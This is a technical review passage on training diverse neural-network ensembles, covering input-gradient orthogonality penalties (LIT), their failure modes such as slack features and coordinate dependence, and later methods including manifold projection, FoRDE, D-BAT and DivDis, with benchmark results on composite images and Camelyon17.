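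Ross et al. also found that, among methods that didn't optimise the squared cosine similarity of input gradients, models with similar gradients tended to have correlated errors. On the random sonar split, for example, gradient similarity and error correlation were both about 0.5 with bagging, while with restarts they were 1 and 0.9. Unlike error correlation, gradient similarity doesn't require labels, so one could use it to check an ensemble's diversity on new, unlabelled data.

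Gradient similarity stops being a reliable sign of diversity once training minimises it directly. On mushroom's random split, LIT's gradient similarity was 0, but its error correlation was still 0.9. Low gradient similarity is therefore much better evidence of diversity in a bagged ensemble than in one trained with LIT.

### What the clinicians saw

Ross and colleagues showed two intensive-care clinicians how the predicted risk of death changed with each feature. In the normally trained networks, risk rose with age and blood urea nitrogen and fell with weight and urine output, all of which made sense. But risk also fell somewhat as creatinine rose. This confused the clinicians because high creatinine, like high blood urea nitrogen, is a sign of kidney failure.

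This is probably because urea nitrogen and creatinine tend to rise together. If their standardised values are almost equal in the training data, a model that scores risk as 2 × urea nitrogen − 0.5 × creatinine gives nearly the same predictions as one that uses 1.5 × urea nitrogen or 1.5 × creatinine. The first model has a negative gradient for creatinine even though patients with high creatinine are at higher risk.

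In a two-model LIT ensemble, one model had a positive gradient for creatinine, and the two models roughly divided the other main features between them. The clinicians found this easier to understand, and the difference between the models helped them see that several features carried overlapping information about organ failure.

This shows that the data allow more than one account of the risk, but not which account is right or whether changing a patient's creatinine would change the risk. The penalty forces the models to use different combinations of features, so how they divide the features is partly a product of the method. The clinicians also already knew how creatinine should relate to the risk. A harder test would be whether such models help experts notice an error they didn't expect.

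The gradients also suggest why LIT did well with 1,000 cases. When Ross and colleagues averaged the gradients of five LIT models trained on that small set, the result resembled the gradients of a model trained on the full dataset. Each LIT model seems to have learned part of what a single network could learn from much more data. The resemblance is visual, though, and Ross and colleagues didn't measure how much of the improvement it explains.

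### Does rewarding diversity help larger networks?

The networks in the 2020 paper were small even by 2020 standards. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct later test of diversity penalties on larger networks. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, they trained nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers with four penalties that encouraged or discouraged differences in predictions.

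Encouraging diversity improved about three quarters of the ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it hurt 61%, made no significant difference to 29% and helped 10%. On ImageNet, a standard set of over a million photographs, three normally trained ResNet-18 networks together reached 71.49% accuracy. Adding a moderate penalty to encourage diversity lowered this to 71.10%, and a strong one lowered it to 70.16%.

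Abe and colleagues attribute this to the same conflict that affects NCL. Large networks get most test examples right with high confidence, and disagreement on those examples can only make the ensemble worse. A penalty would have to create disagreement only where the models would otherwise be wrong, but there is no way to identify those cases in advance during training. Small networks are uncertain or wrong more often, so they have more to gain from disagreement.

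The same pattern appeared on a shifted image test set and on tabular data. On a dataset of forest types, diversity helped networks with two layers of 32 units and hurt networks with eight layers of 1,024. LIT's networks had a single layer of 256 units, much closer in size to the smaller networks, so we can't tell from its good results in 2020 what would happen with large ones.

Abe and colleagues deliberately left out methods that diversify gradients, so their experiments don't test LIT. In their review of earlier work, they put LIT's accuracy gains below 1% on nine of ten datasets and below 3% on the tenth. The AUC results are more favourable, with a gain of 0.09 over restarts on ionosphere's extrapolation split. They also list LIT among methods that need extra data, although the 2020 LIT experiments used only the training set.

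Training an ensemble as one model can also lower its accuracy. *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling* (Buschjäger, Pfahler and Morik, 2020) extended NCL's range between independent and joint training to other loss functions. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) compared the two ends of that range on ImageNet. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.10% accuracy when trained independently and 62.74% when trained jointly.

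The jointly trained models learned to shift their predictions in opposite directions. The shifts cancelled in the average, so the models looked diverse on the training data without having learned anything different, and the apparent diversity didn't carry over to new data. LIT doesn't reward these shifts, because adding a constant to a model's score leaves its input gradient unchanged. However, differences in confidence that don't affect the classification can still satisfy it.

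Some results are more encouraging. Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Negative Correlation Classification*, report that a version of NCL for classifiers works well even when the models share most of their network. In *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025), adding noise to a network's weights and then training each copy separately increased both diversity and ensemble accuracy on small photographs. This method has no diversity penalty, so it doesn't push any model away from a correct prediction.

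But more disagreement doesn't reliably help. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reports that increasing the diversity of an ensemble of diffusion models, a kind of image generator, did not by itself improve the results. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* calls the general problem of encouraging diversity in individual members "still quite open". It also cites evidence that an ensemble of small networks can substantially outperform one larger network on shifted data even when they perform similarly on ordinary test data. So ensembles can help under shift even though penalties on their predictions often fail.

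## Where orthogonal gradients fall short, and what later methods changed

Two models can have orthogonal input gradients and still make the same prediction on every real input. Suppose a feature s is 0 in all real data, and take the models f = x₁ + s and g = x₁ − s. Their gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the squared cosine is 0. But because s is always 0, both models output x₁.

One model can bring the penalty close to zero this way on its own. If g = x₁ and f = x₁ + 10s, the squared cosine is about 0.01, and the steep slope in s does not reduce f's accuracy. In the 2018 workshop paper, Ross and colleagues called such inputs "slack" features and found the problem in convolutional networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Training lowered the penalty by giving the networks enormous gradients at pixels that never change.

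Deleting the constant features doesn't solve this. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly equal, and if x₁ = x₂ in every real image, a model that outputs x₁ and a model that outputs x₂ have orthogonal gradients but make identical predictions on those images. The difference x₁ − x₂ is constant, even if neither pixel is. Ross and colleagues also described this case, in which the models in an ensemble can use alternate pixels of the same image.

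This looks like the two-rule dataset, where x₁ and x₂ also led to the same answer on every training point. But new points in that dataset can fall in the empty quadrants, where the two rules disagree, while neighbouring pixels will still match in new data. The labelled training data may not show which situation holds, so most of the remedies use further information about which inputs can occur.

### Keeping the gradients on the data manifold

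The ordinary penalty also counts the models' responses to input changes that never happen in real data. Ross and colleagues proposed two ways to exclude those responses.

The 2018 proposal was to compress the inputs and apply the penalty to the compressed version. Ross and colleagues tested it on dSprites, a set of small images of single shapes that vary in type, size, rotation and position. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise each image in a few numbers, on the full dataset without labels. They then froze it and trained classifiers on its summaries. In each labelled training image, the size, horizontal position and vertical position were either all above their medians or all below them, so any one of the three was enough to determine the label.

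Models trained in the ordinary way mixed the three rules. With LIT, two of the three models recovered the position rules almost perfectly. The size rule was harder to recover because the autoencoder had mixed size with position in its summaries, and the model that came closest to recovering it didn't fit all the training labels. The autoencoder had also seen combinations of size and position missing from the labelled data. The method therefore suits cases where unlabelled data are more varied than labelled data, which is common but not guaranteed.

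In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Ross and colleagues instead kept the original inputs and projected the gradients onto the data manifold. At each input x, let the columns of a matrix J(x) be tangent vectors, the directions in which real data can vary. The penalty then becomes

E[cos²(J(x)ᵀ∇f(x), J(x)ᵀ∇g(x))]

In the example with s, real data vary only along x₁, so J is the single column (1, 0). Both projected gradients equal 1, so the squared cosine rises from 0 to 1, and the penalty now correctly treats the two models as the same.

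They tried this on a curved two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. The ordinary penalty produced only slightly different boundaries, while the projected one produced boundaries as different as possible. However, they knew the surface's tangent vectors because they had built it themselves. For real data, they suggested estimating the manifold with an autoencoder or with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance.

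### Orthogonality depends on the coordinates

Even when every direction can vary, the angle between two gradients depends on how the data record the underlying causes. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample, which we simplify here. Suppose two separate causes, z₁ and z₂, each predict the label, and the dataset records x = (z₁ − z₂, z₂). A model that uses only z₁ has to compute x₁ + x₂, so its gradient is (1, 1). A model that uses only z₂ has gradient (0, 1). The squared cosine between these gradients is 0.5, even though this is the pair of models we would want.

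Standardising the features may not help. If z₁ and z₂ have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, then x₁ and x₂ already have equal variances, so standardising leaves the squared cosine at 0.5. An autoencoder may not help either, since its summaries are another set of coordinates. Ross and colleagues expected LIT to recover the rules if the learned coordinates differed from the true causes only by an angle-preserving transformation, but the change from (z₁, z₂) to (z₁ − z₂, z₂) doesn't preserve angles.

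Xu and colleagues also proved something worse: the penalty can prefer a model that reuses the first model's information to one that uses new information. Here is a small case. Let a, b and c be three causes that are independent once we know the label, with a and c equally predictive, and let the dataset record x = (a, a + b, c − a − b). The first model uses a + b, which is x₂, so its gradient is (0, 1, 0). For the second model there are two candidates:

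- The model that uses a, which the first model already uses, computes x₁. Its gradient is (1, 0, 0) and the squared cosine is 0.
- The model that uses c, which is new, computes x₂ + x₃. Its gradient is (0, 1, 1) and the squared cosine is 0.5.

Both candidates predict equally well, so the penalty decides between them, and it picks a.

Xu and colleagues avoid gradients. They train a full classifier on all the inputs and divide out the first model's predictions. With two equally common classes, if the full classifier gives a probability of 0.9 (odds of 9) and the first model gives 0.75 (odds of 3), the remaining evidence has odds of 9/3 = 3, a probability of 0.75. The result is the same in any input coordinates. The method requires the two sources of evidence to be independent given the label, and the full classifier to use both.

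The method also requires the classes to overlap, so that no prediction is certain. In the two-rule dataset, each rule determines the label completely, so there are no finite odds to divide. The method therefore doesn't replace LIT where several rules fit perfectly. Xu and colleagues suggest using gradient penalties to get a full classifier that doesn't ignore useful features.

### A test with four known rules

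The clearest test of the manifold problem uses the composite images of Teney and colleagues. Each image combines a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of these pictures is enough to determine the label, but in each of the four test sets only one of them still predicts it. A model that uses only the digit scores about 100% on one test set and 50% on the other three, an average of 62.5%.

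The table gives the accuracy of the best model on each test set, averaged over the four.

| Training method | Number of models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8 | 62.5% |
| Squared cosine penalty | 8 | 63.0% |
| Squared cosine penalty | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| Penalty and manifold constraint (PCA) | 8 | 72.3% |
| Penalty and manifold constraint (autoencoder) | 8 | 76.2% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 8 | 84.8% |
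| Training on data where only the tested picture predicts the label | – | 85.5% |

With eight models, the squared cosine penalty did barely better than ordinary training because nearly all the models still relied on the digit, even though their gradients were orthogonal. Plots of the gradients show that each model used one or a few pixels, mostly within the digit.

Projecting the gradients before computing the penalty, as in the 2020 appendix, failed in early experiments with multilayer networks because the objective was too hard to optimise. Teney and colleagues added a separate penalty instead, the squared distance between each gradient and its projection onto the manifold:

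‖proj(∇f) − ∇f‖²

For f = x₁ + s, the gradient is (1, 1) and its projection is (1, 0), so the penalty is 1. Training can remove this penalty by flattening f's slope in s. Once both f and g are flat in s, their gradients are identical, so the squared cosine penalty captures their shared dependence on x₁.

Fine-tuning then removes both penalties. For each image, it assigns every pixel to the model with the largest gradient there, and replaces that pixel with a random value from another image for the other models. Each model can then be trained for accuracy alone without relying on the digit again. On every picture, the best model comes close to the accuracy of a network trained on images where only that picture predicted the label. On the vehicles, for example, it reached 67.4%, against 68.6% for such a network.

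The comparison somewhat favours the manifold constraint, because Teney and colleagues estimated the manifold from unlabelled training and test images together, and the test images contain combinations of pictures that never occur in training. The result shows that orthogonal gradients are far more useful with a good description of the possible inputs, but not that one can get such a description from the training set.

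### Tumour images from new hospitals

Camelyon17 is a more realistic test. The task is to tell tumour from normal tissue in microscope images, and the test images come from hospitals absent from the training data. Teney and colleagues froze a network already trained on this task and trained 12 linear classifiers on its final features.

Hard projection worked here, probably because linear classifiers are much easier to optimise. Ordinary training reached 68.4% on the new hospitals. The best of the 12 classifiers reached 74.6% with the squared cosine penalty alone and 81.6% with gradients projected onto PCA directions. The frozen network had evidently extracted features useful at the new hospitals, but its own classifier used them poorly.

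However, this was the most favourable of ten pretrained networks. Across all ten, the projected penalty raised accuracy by between 0.1 and 13.2 percentage points, with an average of 6.0. The penalty alone raised it by an average of 2.6 points, and lowered it by 1.5 points on one network.

The "multiverse loss" also trains several linear classifiers with orthogonal weights, all on one shared representation. Malkiel and Wolf applied it to fine-tuned language models in 2021. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a special case of the paper's own gradient penalty. The multiverse loss is meant to improve the shared representation for transfer to other tasks, whereas in the Camelyon17 experiment the representation is fixed and the aim is to find different ways to use it.

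### Choosing the best model

The accuracies above for the composite and tumour images are those of the model that scored best on the test data. Someone using the method would need labels from the new distribution to identify that model, because all the models should do well on the original validation data. On Camelyon17, accuracy on the original hospitals didn't correlate with accuracy on the new ones, and the best classifier for one group of new hospitals was usually not the best for another.

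Taking the maximum also favours any method that produces varied models, because the best of 12 varied classifiers can beat the best of 12 near-copies even if the average hasn't improved. On Camelyon17, the penalty produced classifiers both better and worse than the ordinary one, while ordinary training gave nearly the same classifier every time.

Choosing a good model can take little outside information, though. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the Camelyon17 test images (fewer than 1,000), the models' accuracy on that sample correlated with their accuracy on the test set at 0.9987. A hospital that can label a few hundred of its own images could probably choose a good model. An expert might also choose by inspecting which features each model uses, which was the intended approach in the 2018 workshop paper.

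### Averaging instead of choosing

LIT was designed to avoid this choice by averaging the models, but averaging "completely failed" on the composite images. For example, suppose we have four perfect models, one for each picture, and test them where only the digit determines the label. Choosing the digit model would give 100% accuracy. The other three models' predictions are effectively random, so if all four vote and we break ties at random, the ensemble is right 69% of the time.

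The 2021 paper gives a fairer test of averaging on real photographs. Teney and colleagues developed a similar method independently and found Ross and colleagues' work only after writing their paper. They penalised the dot product of the gradients without squaring it. They first trained the models one after another, but each new model differed only slightly from the last. On composite images, it would switch to using another pixel of the same digit. Training all the models together worked much better.

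For photographs, they multiplied each component of the gradient by the value of its feature before taking the dot product. This worked clearly better on features from a pretrained network, and it happens to remove two of LIT's problems. A feature that is always 0 now contributes nothing, however large its gradient. Units no longer matter either, because multiplying a feature by ten divides its gradient by ten. Features that are constant at other values can still cause problems, as can features that match each other, such as neighbouring pixels.

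One dataset tested whether models could recognise activities in unusual places, such as climbing on ice when the training photographs showed rock climbing. With 64 models, the penalty raised the ensemble's accuracy from 63.1% to 66.1% and the best single model's from 64.9% to 67.1%. On a second dataset, which tests recognition across photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the ensemble improved only from 82.0% to 82.5%, and the best model from 82.9% to 84.2%. Teney and colleagues warned that the gain from averaging isn't universal, and attributed it to the activity dataset, where rules more complex than the default happen to generalise better. They chose the penalty strength on the activity test set, but did the same for the rival methods.

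A further check suggests that the best models' results weren't just luck on one test set. Teney and colleagues took the model that did best on paintings and used it to detect horses and people in a separate collection of photographs. Its average AUC was 0.797, against 0.746 for the best model trained without the penalty.

The 2022 paper also reports a modest ensemble gain on yes/no questions about photographs. An ensemble of sixteen models scored 68.9% with ordinary training and 70.5% with the squared cosine penalty. Adding the manifold constraint improved the best individual models but not the ensemble, which scored 70.3%. Orthogonal gradients can therefore improve averaging on real images, but by much less than one might expect from the best model's results.

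### Repelling gradients where the data vary

*Input-Gradient Space Particle Inference for Neural Network Ensembles* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2023) has the same aim of a better ensemble but replaces the squared cosine. Its method, FoRDE, scales each gradient to length 1 and pushes the networks' gradients apart, more strongly when they are close together. The squared distance between two scaled gradients is 2 − 2cos, which is 0 when they are aligned, 2 when they are orthogonal and 4 when they are opposite. FoRDE therefore treats opposite gradients as more different than orthogonal ones, unlike LIT.

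FoRDE also uses PCA to weight each direction by how much the training data vary along it. It treats the gradients of x₁ + s and x₁ − s as the same, because they differ only along the constant feature s, where the variance is 0.

But the weighting is poorly suited to the two-rule dataset. If both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and always share a sign, the data have seven times as much variance along the diagonal x₁ + x₂ as along x₁ − x₂. The gradients of the two rules, (1, 0) and (0, 1), differ only along x₁ − x₂, so the repulsion is weakest in the direction that separates them. FoRDE adapts its overall scale during training, but that doesn't change the ratio between the two directions.

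This matters less for blurred or noisy images, where relying on the main directions of variation is a sensible way to resist small disturbances. Trinh and colleagues report that FoRDE significantly outperformed deep ensembles, which are large-network versions of random restarts, in accuracy and calibration on corrupted images. Calibration is how well a model's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. FoRDE was much slower to train, however. With ten ResNet-18 networks and a standard set of small photographs, one pass through the training data took FoRDE about 101 seconds, compared with 31 for a deep ensemble.

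### Disagreeing on unlabelled data

Two methods from 2022, D-BAT (Pagliardini and colleagues) and DivDis (Lee and colleagues), compare the models' predictions instead of their input gradients. They train the models to disagree on unlabelled inputs from outside the training distribution. In the two-rule example, the models would fit the labelled points while a second loss term rewarded different predictions on unlabelled points in the empty quadrants. Constant features and changes of coordinates are no longer a problem, because this term doesn't reward models that make the same predictions.

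How well this approach works depends on where the unlabelled points lie. If they all lie in quadrants with no training data, the models can disagree on every one without losing any training accuracy. If half of them lie in quadrants that do contain training data, full disagreement would make one of two models wrong at each of those points. This is the same conflict between accuracy and diversity that limits negative correlation learning. If the unlabelled data leave the same quadrants empty as the training data, the models have nothing useful to disagree about.

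Teney and colleagues pointed out that D-BAT and DivDis each trained only two models, too few to separate the four rules in their composite images. With yes/no labels, three models can't all disagree at the same point, because at least two must give the same answer. Orthogonal gradients avoid this limit when there are enough features.
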